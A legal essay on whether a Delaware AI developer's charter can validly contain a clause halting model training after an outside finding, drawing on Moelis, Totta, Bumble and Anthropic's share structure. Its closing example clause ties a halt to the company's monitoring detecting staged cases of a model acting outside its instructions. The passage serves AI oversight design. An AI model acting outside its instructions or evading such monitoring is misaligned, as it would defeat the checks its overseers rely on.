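The argument for the clause combines three rules. A charter may limit the board's power, section 102(d) lets such a limit depend on an outside fact, and a determination by "any person or body" is a fact. By this argument, a charter may forbid training as soon as a named body makes a finding the charter specifies.

Recent case law suggests that a charter may take important decisions away from the board. The agreement in *Moelis* gave the bank's founder a veto over eighteen kinds of decision. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, Laster (2026) reads the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Moelis* as accepting that the bank could validly have put all the challenged terms in its charter.

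The company in *Dollens* had given its founders and a few other early owners a similar veto. As long as they held a tenth of the stock, the company needed their approval to enter "any material new line of business". That veto is close to the power a stop clause creates.

Those vetoes belonged to stockholders, and a testing laboratory usually owns no stock. This difference does not seem to matter under the statute. Section 102(b)(1) does not restrict who may have a say when a charter limits the board's powers. Under section 141(a), if a charter moves the board's powers elsewhere, the "person or persons" it names shall exercise them, and the section does not require them to be stockholders.

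### The delegation objection and *Jackson v. Turnbull*

The objection is that directors must use their own judgment, not delegate it to someone else. In *Seavitt*, Laster traces the usual test to *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Six stockholders had agreed to do their best to make their board representatives vote as eight agents decided. At least seven agents had to agree, or an arbitrator would decide. The Court of Chancery held the agreement invalid because it tended to "limit in a substantial way the freedom of director decisions".

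In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the trustees had agreed in advance who would fill future vacancies among them. The court held that they had to use their best judgment when each vacancy arose. An AI developer's directors could object to a stop clause on the same ground, since in 2030 they would know far more about AI than the founders did when they wrote it.

A stop clause would limit directors at least as much as either of these agreements did. But both agreements were outside the charter, and section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to limit directors' authority. Even the 2024 trial ruling in *Moelis*, since reversed, held only that a company must impose such constraints through its charter, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists*. A flat ban on training would also bind later directors who disagreed with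 it, but it would not delegate their authority to anyone.

The objection has more force where the DGCL itself gives the board a specific task. For a merger, a sale of substantially all the company's assets or a charter amendment, the board must act first and the stockholders then vote. Laster treats that order as fixed. In *Jackson v. Turnbull*, decided in February 1994, directors had approved a merger, set a minimum price and left the final decision on any higher price to a third party. The Court of Chancery called this "delegation of the directors' statutory responsibility" and held it impermissible. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the same year.

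The Delaware General Assembly responded with the 1996 act, which lets merger terms depend on a third party's determination. Directors can now agree to merge at whatever price an appraiser determines, if the merger agreement explains how the appraiser's figure sets the price.

Under the amendment, directors must still decide whether to merge and approve the agreement, including the method of pricing, and a stockholder can still sue them if they approve it disloyally. But the appraiser's figure is now an input to a term the directors have approved, whereas the court in *Jackson* had treated it as a decision made in their place.

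Section 102(d) uses the same definition of "facts". Anyone who argued that a stop clause repeats the error in *Jackson* would have to explain why this definition resolves the objection for a merger price but not for a charter provision. One possible explanation is that a price is one term of a deal that the current directors have chosen, while a stop clause may halt a business that they want to continue. The link between *Jackson* and the amendment also rests on a short footnote by Laster in *Seavitt*, because the 1996 act gives no reasons. Still, the charter exception in section 141(a) would protect a stop clause even if the legislature had never considered *Jackson*.

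*Jackson* would matter more if the clause had a further consequence, such as requiring the company to sell its models to a nonprofit once body B made its finding. If the models were substantially all of the company's assets, the sale would need a board decision and a stockholder vote, and the finding could not replace either. Halting training doesn't raise this problem, because no section of the DGCL requires the board to approve a training run.

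### A condition or a power to decide

How much the charter settles for itself also affects the strength of the objection. Three wordings divide the work between body B and the charter differently:

| Clause | Charter wording | What body B decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Once body B finds that a model can do X, the corporation shall not train models of type Y. | Whether the model can do X |
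| Consent | The corporation shall not train models of type Y without body B's consent. | Whether each training run may go ahead |
| Directions | The corporation shall follow body B's directions on training. | What the company must do |

The finding clause fits section 102(d) best, because the charter fixes the consequence and body B only reports whether the model can do X.

Under the consent clause, body B could refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a dispute over its fee or sympathy for a competitor. Giving or refusing consent is an "action by any person or body", so section 102(d) might still cover it. Section 141(a) and the reasoning in *Moelis* support the clause more firmly, since the founder's vetoes in that case were consent rights of the same kind.

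Under the directions clause, body B would be running part of the company. This may also be lawful, since Laster upheld a provision in N-able's charter that let two investors choose the size of the board. But a charter that gave B such broad power would have to rely on section 141(a), which transfers the board's duties along with its powers. B might then owe the company and its stockholders a director's duty of loyalty. That would be awkward for a safety laboratory, whose job is to report dangers even when doing so costs stockholders money.

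A finding clause can turn into a consent clause if the fact to be found is vague. A body that has to find that a model is "unsafe to train" has nearly as much freedom as if the company needed its permission. A drafter can check for this by asking whether the body could change its answer without changing its view of the model. An honest evaluator could not do so if the test were whether the model can help a novice make a nerve agent, but could easily do so if the test were whether the model is "unsafe", by becoming more or less cautious.

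A finding can be valid even if it requires expert judgment. Valuing a company for a merger takes a great deal of judgment, and the merger statute now allows a third party's valuation to set the price.

### Regulators, courts and private evaluators

The clause could apply once a named regulator orders any developer to withdraw a model because it can do X. Such an order has a date and an author, and the company cannot issue or revise it. Under the text of section 102(d), the order is a fact, and casino charters like Tropicana's already depend on regulators' determinations. No Delaware court has ruled on a charter that used a regulator's order to halt a whole line of business, but such an order is the least doubtful of the outside triggers.

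The clause adds little if the order already binds the company by law. It is more useful when the order concerns another developer's model, or when an agency can publish findings but cannot forbid anything. The practical weakness is that the regulator may never examine the models, because an agency sets its own priorities and a charter cannot require it to test them.

A court's judgment is also an event, so a charter could halt training once a court finds that the company's model caused a death. Judges hear evidence from both sides, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as one laboratory's opinion. But courts decide disputes that someone brings to them, and Delaware courts generally refuse to give advisory opinions, so a clause could not simply have the Court of Chancery decide whether a new model is too dangerous to train.

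Courts are also slow for this purpose. *CCSB Financial Corp. v. Totta* (Seitz, 2023) concerned a board election held in January 2021 and was decided on appeal in July 2023, even though the case used a summary procedure for such disputes. The trial court's decision came sixteen months after the election. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. The clause would also have to specify whether the halt begins with the trial judgment or only after the appeal.

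Being paid by the company does not disqualify a private evaluator from making the determination. Section 102(d) lets the corporation itself make the determination, so it can hardly exclude a contractor the corporation pays. Companies also pay the agencies that rate their stock, and dividend terms depend on those ratings.

It is unsettled how independent an evaluator must be before a court treats its finding as separate from the company's own. If management could replace the evaluator each year, it could keep doing so until it found one that never reported a danger. The charter provision would remain valid on its face, but a stockholder could challenge the directors' choice of evaluator as disloyal. This risk is a reason to name the evaluator in the charter and set a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

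Any competent laboratory will revise its evaluation methods, since tests of AI models become outdated quickly. A revision matters for the charter if it also changes which capability halts training. If the charter halts training when a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, a better test only measures that ability more accurately. But suppose the charter halts training once the laboratory rates a model at "Level 4" on its own scale. If the laboratory later widens Level 4 to include models that can write convincing phishing emails, the charter will forbid much more than it did before, without any stockholder having voted on the change.

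Delaware law does not settle this last case. The laboratory's scale falls between the private contract that Laster rejected in *Seavitt* and the federal regulation that he was willing to accept. A court would probably accept the clause, because stock terms have depended on agency ratings for decades, and rating agencies revise their methods too. The clause would be much harder to defend if the developer's employees helped to revise the scale. A drafter can avoid most of the risk by defining X in the charter and leaving only the choice of tests to the laboratory.

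### *CCSB Financial Corp. v. Totta*

A charter provision may also depend on the company's own finding, because the definition of "facts" includes a determination by "the corporation". *Totta* is the most important Delaware decision on how far a charter can protect such a finding.

CCSB was the holding company of a small savings bank near Kansas City, Missouri. Its charter barred any "person" who owned more than 10% of the common stock from voting the excess, and the definition of a person included "a group acting in concert". The board could determine who belonged to such a group, and its determination was "conclusive and binding upon the Corporation and its stockholders" if it acted in good faith and on the information reasonably available.

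The limit dated from 2002, and the board had never applied it before the disputed election, although at least one stockholder had voted shares above it in the meantime. The chief executive, Mario Usera, later said those votes had not affected the result.

David Johnson, an investor who had tried for years to gain more influence over the bank, owned just under 10%. In November 2020, shortly before the date that fixed who could vote, he sold 19,500 shares at the market price to a company owned by his friend David Watson. Watson's company then had 37,175 shares. For the January 2021 election, a firm Johnson owned nominated three candidates, including Watson's son, for three of the seven board seats.

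On the day of the stockholders' meeting, the board decided that Johnson, Watson and four others were acting in concert. Together they held 111,723 shares, about 15% of the total. The board told the inspector of elections not to count the votes above the limit, including all the votes of Watson's company. The inspector was CCSB's lawyer, and she made no inquiries of her own.

| | Incumbent directors | Johnson's candidates |
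| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes as the inspector counted them | 359,336 | 322,859 |
| Votes with the 37,175 shares included | 359,336 | 360,034 |

The incumbents therefore kept their seats only because of the exclusion. They would otherwise have lost by 698 votes.

The losing side sued, and the Court of Chancery applied two tests to the board's action. The first was whether the charter authorized the exclusion. The charter did not define "acting in concert", so the court used a dictionary and concluded that the phrase required an agreement, arrangement or understanding about voting or disposing of shares. The court believed Watson's testimony that he had made no agreement about his votes, and it did not find his vote for his son suspicious.

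The board's treatment of its own side weakened its case. Usera had arranged for the company and its insiders to make 23 purchases of stock from holders he considered friendly. CCSB insisted that these insiders were not acting in concert. The inspector disqualified about 4,100 of Usera's own votes because he had reported owning more than 10%, but the board never investigated whether he and his allies formed a group.

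The court then asked whether the exclusion was fair to stockholders. According to Potter Anderson's *Totta v. CCSB Fin. Corp*, a board that acts mainly to obstruct a stockholder vote must show a compelling justification. CCSB said it was defending itself against a corporate raider. The court rejected this because Johnson's candidates would have held only three of seven seats, too few to control the board.

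On appeal, CCSB argued that the "conclusive and binding" wording left the directors' duties unchanged and altered only the standard by which a court reviewed their decisions. Seitz saw no real difference, because a board that improperly interferes with an election breaches its duty of loyalty, and CCSB's reading would have kept the court from acting on that breach. He held that section 102(b)(7) and Delaware's public policy both forbid a charter to excuse disloyalty. Unlike the founders of a limited liability company or a partnership, the founders of a corporation cannot agree to give up such duties.

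The reliance on section 102(b)(7) is a little strained, because that paragraph deals with directors' liability for damages, while the plaintiffs wanted the election result corrected and had sued only the company. The public policy ground fits the case better, because a charter that made the board the final judge of its own conduct would make the directors' duty of loyalty to stockholders unenforceable.

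The legislature has more freedom than a company's founders. Senate Bill 21, enacted in 2025, narrowed court review of some transactions with insiders, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it, as Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* reports. A charter cannot narrow court review in this way on its own authority.

The court in *Totta* did not decide whether section 102(b)(1) authorized the "conclusive and binding" provision, because the plaintiffs had not argued that it didn't. It also did not rule on whether the board had a compelling justification, because the exclusion had already failed under the charter. Nor did it discuss section 102(d), which lets a board's determination operate as a fact. But after *Totta*, a company could hardly argue that section 102(d) also protects the directors who made the determination from review.

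### When a stop clause waits for the board

A developer might prefer to keep the decision inside the company:

> If the board determines that a model can do X, the corporation shall not train models of type Y.

Section 102(d) allows a charter provision to depend on a determination by the company itself, but the board may never make that determination. CCSB's directors left their voting limit unused for eighteen years, then applied it when their seats were at risk. An AI developer's directors would usually have strong reasons not to apply a stop clause, since doing so would halt their own business. Until they made the determination, continued training would not breach the charter.

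A stockholder could respond that the directors breached their duty by staying silent. That claim would be hard to win unless the charter required a decision by a certain date. The stockholder would have to show that the directors acted disloyally or in bad faith, for instance by ignoring test results they knew met the definition of X. Directors who had read the results and sincerely found them inconclusive would probably be safe.

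If the board does make the finding, stockholders who want training to continue may sue. CCSB's voting limit depended on whether stockholders were actually acting in concert, so the court could examine that question itself. The clause above depends on the board's determination, so a court checking compliance with the charter would ask only whether the board had made it. If the clause instead applied "if a model can do X, as the board may determine", a stockholder could try to prove that the model cannot do X. No court has drawn this distinction, but it follows from treating a determination as itself a fact.

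Under either wording, a court could still ask why the board acted. It would readily uphold most honest findings, because the business judgment rule protects directors who have no personal stake in the result. The stricter review in *Totta* applied because the board had interfered with an election. A court would probably look more closely at a board that suddenly found its model dangerous while a hostile bidder was trying to buy the company, or at directors who had invested in a competitor.

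A charter cannot prevent that inquiry by calling the board's finding conclusive. Such a provision might still settle a good-faith dispute about the evidence in the board's favor, since Seitz based his decision on disloyalty. The Court of Chancery had held more broadly that no such provision can prevent a court from applying equitable principles. A cautious drafter would therefore avoid calling the board's finding conclusive.

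### Whether an outsider's finding can be final

The reasoning in *Totta* depends on directors' duty of loyalty to the company, which they may not excuse themselves from. An independent laboratory ordinarily owes the company's stockholders no such duty. A charter that made the laboratory's finding "conclusive and binding" would not excuse a disloyal director, so *Totta* would not seem to invalidate that wording.

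Merger agreements often let an accountant settle a disputed price, and Delaware courts generally enforce terms that make the accountant's figure final. A court that treated a laboratory's finding the same way would not repeat the laboratory's tests, but it would still check that the laboratory had made the finding the charter describes and that nobody had obtained it by fraud. However, merger agreements are contracts between two parties, and no Delaware decision has applied this approach to a charter provision that stops a business.

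The directors would remain answerable for their own part in the process, which might include choosing the laboratory, supplying its evidence and deciding whether to renew its contract. In CCSB, the inspector of elections was formally responsible for counting the votes, but she relied entirely on the board's letter, and the courts treated the exclusion of votes as the board's own act. If a laboratory certified a model as safe after reading only management's summary, a court could well treat the certificate as the board's own act too.

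*Totta* also suggests that an outside finding may not be decisive if the charter does not name it. CCSB argued on appeal that the Federal Reserve had already linked Johnson with Watson's family when it objected in 2019 to Johnson's transfer of 30,000 shares to a company associated with Watson's son. Seitz found that CCSB had raised the point too late, and added that a federal finding "could inform" the question under the charter but would not automatically answer it. The charter did not mention the federal law on control of banks, which also used a broader test under which people could act in concert through "parallel action" without an express agreement.

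A stop clause would have the same limit. If only a named laboratory's findings could trigger it, training could continue even after a government institute issued an alarming report on the company's newest model. The directors' ordinary duties would still require them to take the report seriously.

Directors may ask for an exception in case a halt conflicts with their duties to stockholders. The settlement in *Dollens* has one that lets the board act without the founders' approval if it "should reasonably determine" that its fiduciary duties make this necessary. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first, and Laster observed that the founders could challenge the board's decision in court. The exception gave that board back some of the power it had lost, but in a stop clause it would let the directors overrule the laboratory by deciding that stockholders needed the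 training to continue.

A charter does not need such an exception to be valid. Directors owe their duties within the limits of the charter, so loyalty to stockholders does not require them to do what it forbids. If they think the halt is a mistake, they can propose an amendment and ask the stockholders to vote for it.

The clause could halt training after a finding by either a named laboratory or a named regulator, which would combine the laboratory's speed with the regulator's independence. The board's own finding could be a third trigger, since the company may see a danger months before anyone outside does. The directors could not prevent a halt by staying silent, as long as the clause never required the board's finding.

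## What "clearly and explicitly set forth" requires

A charter that names a laboratory or a regulator identifies who makes the finding, but a condition in section 102(d), known as a proviso, also requires the charter to set out "clearly and explicitly" what effect the finding has.

### Clarity about the effect of the fact

The proviso governs the link between the fact and the provision. How precisely the charter must describe the fact itself is a separate matter, which falls under the word "ascertainable". Compare a clause about dangerous models with one about novices:

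> If body B finds that a model is dangerous, the corporation shall not start any training run above 10^26 operations until B withdraws the finding.

> If body B finds that a model raises novices' success rate on task T from 10% to 50%, the corporation shall adjust its training accordingly.

The clause about dangerous models describes the fact loosely, which gives B wide discretion. But anyone can tell what the company may not do after the finding and when the ban ends, so it should satisfy the proviso. The clause about novices describes the fact almost exactly but should fail, because "adjust its training accordingly" could mean anything from an extra test to a complete halt.

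The history of the rule supports this reading. Laster (2023), in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc*, traces the idea of outside facts to a 1974 amendment to the merger statute. According to the Delaware State Bar Association's commentary on that amendment, a merger agreement had to make clear "the precise way that these facts will affect the exchange ratio". Commentary on the 1983 rule on stock used almost the same words. In both, "precise" describes how the facts operate, not the facts themselves. But the legislature enacted the milder word "clearly", so a court might accept less than precision.

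*Bicoastal* is consistent with this. The charter's reference to "any contract" was about as broad as a description of outside facts can be, but the consequence, a ban on redeeming the stock, was plain.

### "Explicitly" and "expressly"

The stock rule in section 151(a) of the Delaware Code uses "clearly and expressly" where section 102(d) uses "clearly and explicitly". An express term is written down rather than implied, while "explicit" can also suggest detail. Someone challenging a stop clause could therefore argue that a clause might be express enough for preferred stock but too vague for the rest of the charter.

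The argument has little support, because none of *Bumble*, *Bicoastal* and *Seavitt* depended on the difference between the two phrases. *Bumble* treats section 102(d) as the general version of the same concept and does not compare the phrases. *Bicoastal* predates section 102(d). *Seavitt* did apply section 102(d), but N-able's bare "subject to" would have failed under either phrase.

They also leave open how much detail is enough. The courts in *Bicoastal* and *Bumble* upheld the provisions before them without setting a general test. The better guide is the text that courts have accepted, especially in disputes over stockholders' votes.

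### Voting formulas that courts upheld

Each share of a Delaware corporation carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. In *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker* (1977), the charter gave each stockholder one vote a share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares above that. An owner of 250 shares therefore had:

> 50 + (250 − 50) / 20 = 60 votes

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this scale. In *Williams v. Geier* (1987), the Court of Chancery upheld a charter rule that gave a share ten votes if its owner had held it since before the company adopted the rule, or for three continuous years after buying it. In *Sagusa v. Magellan Petroleum Corp.* (1993), a challenge failed against a rule that gave each stockholder one vote regardless of how many shares they held.

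*Bumble* concerned the dating-app company whose charter *Seavitt* later discussed. Each Class A share carried one vote, or ten if it belonged to a "Principal Stockholder", meaning a party to a published stockholders agreement. Those parties, the founder Whitney Wolfe Herd and the investment firm Blackstone, together held 92.2% of the votes. A public stockholder sued, and Laster upheld the arrangement.

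| Case | Outside fact | Votes for an owner of 250 shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Providence* | How many shares the owner holds | 60 |
| *Williams* | When the owner acquired the shares | 250, or 2,500 for a long-term holder |
| *Sagusa* | How many shares the owner holds | 1 |
| *Bumble* | Whether the owner is a party to the agreement | 250, or 2,500 for a party |

The descriptions in the middle column come from *Bumble*, where Laster recast each older case as one about a charter provision that depended on an outside fact. The justices in *Providence* could not have seen their case that way, because section 151(a) did not mention outside facts until six years later. They relied mainly on section 212(a), which contains the one-vote default, and reasoned that the charter limited a large stockholder's personal right to vote without varying the voting power of the stock. Laster thought they reached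 the right result for a bad reason, because a charter that fixes how many votes a share carries also fixes how many votes its owner can cast.

For this reason, the older cases are weak evidence of how clear a charter's formula must be, though they do show that the formula's result may differ from one stockholder to the next. *Providence* is no evidence of the clarity required, because in 1977 there was no proviso on stock terms to apply.

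The *Providence* charter was not entirely clear. It also provided that nobody could "vote upon more than one fourth part" of the outstanding shares. Laster summarizes this as a cap on votes equal to 25% of the number of shares, which would almost never matter. In a company with 10,000 shares, a person who owned all of them would have only 547.5 votes under the scale, far below the cap of 2,500. The words could instead limit how many shares count under the scale, which would affect anyone who owned more than a quarter of the stock. The court could uphold the scheme without choosing between these readings, but an inspector counting such a stockholder's votes would have had to choose.

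Laster's own version of the formula contains a slip that is a useful warning to drafters. To show that the scale could just as well define the votes each share carries, he rewrote it in those terms. For an owner of N shares, where N is more than 50, the version in his opinion gives each share:

> 50/N + (N − 50)/20 votes

For an owner of 250 shares, the formula gives 10.2 votes a share, or 2,550 in total, when the answer should be 60. The second part of the formula also needs to be divided by N, which would give each share 0.24 of a vote. The slip doesn't affect Laster's reasoning, but in a filed charter it would have multiplied this owner's votes by more than forty, and the company might have had to ask a court or its stockholders to correct the text.

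A provision can be complicated and still satisfy the statute. Bumble had issued one Class B share to Herd and one to Blackstone. Each share's votes equaled the number of units its owner held in a related partnership, multiplied by an exchange rate and then by ten. Herd's 25,000,817 units gave her share 250,008,170 votes. Laster called the wording "stunningly complex" and upheld it. A reader who knew the unit count and the exchange rate could calculate the number of votes.

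The plaintiff's best objection was that the insiders controlled the outside fact. They could admit someone to the ten-vote group by adding that person to the agreement, while ordinary stockholders had no way to join. Laster replied that a charter could lawfully give ten votes a share to "Amy, Bob, and Charlotte" by name, so a more flexible group was also lawful. The same rule must apply to every share in a class, but it can produce different results for different owners. He added that voting power could even depend on a determination by any person or body. That remark matches the statute's text, but it does not bind later courts because no such determination was at issue in *Bumble*.

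Laster decided only that the provisions complied with the DGCL. Leary, Strauss and Barnett point out in *Chancery Court Upholds Identity-Based Voting Within Single Class of Stock* that a stockholder can still challenge such a provision, or its use in a particular case, as inequitable. A stop clause would be open to the same challenge even if it were perfectly clear.

### Outside facts in the Anthropic and OpenAI charters

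Anthropic's charter contains terms of this kind, and they directly affect who controls the company. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust's power to elect directors, which it holds through Class T stock created for it, grew as the company passed milestones of time and funding. The trust's seats were to rise from one to two and then to three out of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

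The charter in force in 2024 defined the "Final Phase-In Date" as the earlier of May 24, 2027 and a date eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The outside fact in the funding test was the board's determination rather than the arrival of the money. Directors who wanted to keep the trust weak could therefore have delayed the determination, but only until the fixed date. A stop clause that depends on the board's own finding has the same weakness, and a fixed date is one way to limit it.

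The funding test seems to have come first. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust was expected to gain its third seat in November 2024, two and a half years before the fixed date. The same source also reports that, under a separate provision, a different voting threshold began to apply to changes in the trust's powers one year after the Final Phase-In Date. A charter can thus attach several consequences to one outside fact, each with its own starting date.

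By the autumn of 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust elected four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the four was vacant and that the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's three directors could therefore have been outvoted on a question that split the board evenly.

That version of the charter also contained the provision that comes closest to a stop clause. It required the company to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes the purpose was to let the trust object through the directors it had elected. But the provision required only notice, so the transfer could go ahead if the directors did nothing. It also applied to transferring a model, not training one.

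Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its public offering had closed. Several rights in the new share structure depend on events outside the charter, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

- The founders' Class F share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company that owns it for 90 days.
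- If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote that share, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares.
- Class N shares become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so a few resignations could shift control of the company without a charter amendment. These accounts describe the October filing. Some details may have changed, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17.

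None of these rights depends on what a model can do. The summary of the share structure at the front of the October filing doesn't mention a stop clause, and neither do the accounts by Lichtenberg and loops. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, which would be an odd statement if the trust could order a halt. A stop clause in Anthropic's charter therefore seems unlikely, but summaries can omit provisions, so only the full text could settle the question.

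The question remains open for OpenAI. Anyone can order its operating company's charter from the state, but a public-benefit purpose in it would not count as a stop clause, however strongly worded.

### Five questions for the text

Both the voting formulas and Anthropic's terms tell the reader what changes, for whom, by how much, from when and until when. No court has adopted this list as a test, but a provision that covers every item on it has explained how its outside fact operates.

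| Question | Bumble's ten-vote right | Anthropic's final phase-in | Anthropic's Class F share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes? | Votes on each Class A share | Directors the trust elects | The founders' voting control |
| For whom? | Parties to the stockholders agreement | The trust | The company the founders own |
| From when? | While a party holds the share | May 24, 2027, or eight months after the funding determination, if earlier | After 90 days with fewer than three founders |
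| By how much? | From one vote to ten | From two seats to three, out of five | From 50.1% of the general vote to none |
| Until when? | Seven years after the public offering, or earlier if the parties hold under 7.5% of the equity | No end date | Permanently |

**What changes** is the easiest point to leave unclear. loops reports that earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval from either 61% of the directors or one particular director for certain matters listed in a secret agreement. A reader of the charter could see that some decisions needed approval, but not which ones. Since *Seavitt*, that list could also be challenged as a rule outside the charter.

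The word "training" in a stop clause can leave the same gap. A developer first trains a model on text, then improves it with reinforcement learning, and may keep adjusting it for months after release. A charter that requires the company to "halt training" after a finding does not specify whether the later stages must stop. It also does not prevent the company from selling a finished model that has the dangerous ability.

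**For whom** covers both the people and the models that the provision affects. Bumble identified its favored stockholders through a public agreement. Anthropic's charter, as loops describes it, took its definition of "Founders" from a voting agreement that was not public, so *Bumble* does not settle whether that definition was clear enough.

A stop clause raises a corresponding problem because large companies often work through subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons. A ban on training by "the corporation" might not reach a subsidiary that owns the computers and employs the engineers. The text also has to identify the models covered. If body B finds that one model can help a novice make a nerve agent, the ban could cover only that model, every model at least as capable, or all frontier models.

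**From when** the ban applies matters because training runs take weeks or months. Suppose a laboratory signs its finding on day 40 of a 60-day run, the company receives it on day 45 and the public learns of it on day 61. A ban that begins on publication would take effect after the run had ended. If the ban begins on signature but forbids the company only to "start" a run, the last twenty days of training can continue. Each of these rules is clear, and a charter could validly adopt any of them. A clause that says only that the ban begins "after a finding" lets the company choose which rule applies.

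A delay can be deliberate. Anthropic's trust had to wait eight months after the funding determination, and the 90-day period for the Class F share presumably prevents the founders from losing control because of a short gap in membership. A stop clause might allow a few days to shut down a training run safely. The charter then has to state the number of days, because an engineer who wants to save work in progress and a stockholder who fears the model would interpret "promptly" differently.

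**By how much** applies to any consequence that comes in degrees. The rule for a deadlock among Anthropic's founders is a good example. Suppose the company had a stop clause that needed 80% of the votes to repeal, the founders could not agree, and the Class A shares all voted, splitting 60% to 40% for repeal. If the Class F votes divide in the same proportions, repeal gets 60% and fails. If they all go to the majority side, repeal gets:

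> 50.1% + (0.6 × 49.9%) ≈ 80.04%

and passes. Lichtenberg's account points to a proportional division. But if the charter provided only that the share "follows the Class A vote", either method would be a fair reading, and the fate of the ban would depend on which one the company used.

A complete ban avoids this difficulty because there is nothing to calculate. A clause that makes the company "substantially reduce" its training needs a figure, such as a maximum number of operations for each run, and a baseline if the figure is a percentage. Section 151(e) of the DGCL has a similar requirement for convertible stock. Shares may convert into another class when a specified event occurs, but the charter or the board's resolution has to state the price or rate of exchange and any adjustments.

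**When the ban ends** is the question drafters can most safely leave unanswered, because a ban with no stated end clearly continues until the stockholders amend the charter. That may be harsher than the founders intended. It is riskier to say that the ban lasts "until the risk has passed" without naming who decides, because management will then be the first to judge whether it has.

Bumble's charter sets detailed conditions for when its ten-vote right ends. The right lapses after seven years, or earlier if the favored holders' stake falls below 7.5%. Herd also loses hers if she is neither an employee nor a director. A stop clause could likewise combine an event, such as a new finding by body B, with a time limit, although a time limit would allow training to resume even if the danger remained.

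### When the text leaves a question open

A court can fill some gaps by ordinary interpretation. If only one reading of the clause makes sense, the court will probably adopt it, and the clause will satisfy the proviso. But Delaware courts tend to read restrictive charter terms narrowly, so a real ambiguity in a stop clause would probably leave the company free to train.

Section 102(d) permits charter provisions that depend on outside facts only if they are clear, but it does not state what happens to a provision that isn't. A clause that says "adjust its training accordingly" would most likely have no effect, because it is too vague to interpret. To enforce it, a judge would have to invent a restriction that stockholders never voted on.

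A partly defective clause is harder to predict. Suppose the charter provides:

> Once body B makes a finding on safety, the corporation shall not train models of type Y.

The ban is clear, but the charter does not specify whether a favorable finding also triggers it. A court would surely reject that reading as absurd, but it might still be unsure how unfavorable the finding had to be. If it found the trigger too unclear to use, it could in theory strike the words before the comma, as the *Seavitt* court disregarded N-able's references. That would leave an immediate and permanent ban, which is much stricter than anything the stockholders approved. A court would more likely strike the whole sentence, and the company could then train whatever it liked. No Delaware court seems to have faced this choice with a clause that shuts down a business.

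A conditional exception fails in the opposite way. If the charter forbids training type Y models "except as body B's findings may allow", and the court disregards the exception because nothing explains how the findings operate, the ban remains. Whether the drafter makes the ban the rule or the exception can therefore decide whether a drafting mistake leaves the company barred from training these models or free to train them. Founders who care most about safety might prefer a ban with an exception for that reason, though investors would see a risk that a mistake could block training.

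An unclear clause can fail long before a court rules on it, because management interprets it first, with a training run under way and competitors close behind. If the directors adopt a plausible reading that lets the run continue, a stockholder who disagrees can ask a court to stop the run, but would struggle to hold the directors personally liable, since an honest mistake about an ambiguous charter is not bad faith. The stockholder would also need a quick decision, because if the case took as long as *Totta*, a 60-day training run would end more than a year before the trial court ruled.

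## A stop clause drafted and tested

A founder who had read none of the Delaware cases might write a stop clause like this:

> The corporation shall pause frontier development if its models pose catastrophic risk, subject to its safety framework.

It sounds firm, but almost every phrase would help the company keep training.

| Words | Defect |
| --- | --- |
| "The corporation" | A subsidiary or contractor could do the training instead |
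| "shall pause" | The pause has no starting hour and no end |
| "frontier development" | This could mean the initial training run, the later stages or all research on large models |
| "if its models pose" | Nobody has the job of deciding whether they do |
| "catastrophic risk" | The clause sets no level of probability or harm |
| "subject to its safety framework" | The rules are in another document, which management can rewrite |

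Under *Seavitt*, a court would probably disregard the reference to the framework. The duty to pause would then have no exceptions, but a judge still could not tell when it had begun, so the clause would be little stricter in practice.

Even if a court gave effect to the reference, the company could loosen the rule on its own. *AI Governance*, an opinion essay from the investment fund Variant, points out that Anthropic's safety policy includes terms for amending it, and that OpenAI's framework lets the company "adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The essay argues that a charter should contain commitments a court can check against the facts, such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

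### A better clause, one paragraph at a time

The following clause is an illustration. The Alder Institute and the Birch Laboratory are imaginary testing organizations, and the numbers are examples rather than recommendations. The clause would form one article of a charter and begin by naming the determining body:

> 1. The Evaluator is the Alder Institute or any organization that takes over its work of testing AI models. If there is no such organization, or if it resigns or loses its position under paragraph 9, the Evaluator is the Birch Laboratory, unless it declines. The board may not remove or replace the Evaluator.

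The ban on removal is there because of what happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, the deal gave an independent board power to defend the company's social mission. According to Variant, the board still had that power in 2025, when the company's new owner, Magnum, decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them. The dispute is still in court.

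A mistaken finding could cost the company a great deal, so a small nonprofit would want protection from lawsuits before taking the job. The protection for careless directors in section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code can also cover anyone else who exercises the board's powers under the charter. But the Evaluator only makes findings, so its protection would probably have to come from its contract with the company.

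The clause then defines the finding:

> 2. A Halt Finding is a statement by the Evaluator that (a) a model the corporation has trained or partly trained completed, without human help, at least half of a set of 100 or more AI research tasks that would each take a skilled person at least 40 hours; and (b) when the Evaluator staged 1,000 cases in which that model acted outside its instructions, the corporation's monitoring detected fewer than 990 of them.

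The Evaluator can issue a Halt Finding only if both parts are true. It can issue one if a model completes 57 of 100 tasks and the company's monitoring detects 962 of the 1,000 cases, but not if the monitoring detects 995, however capable the model is.

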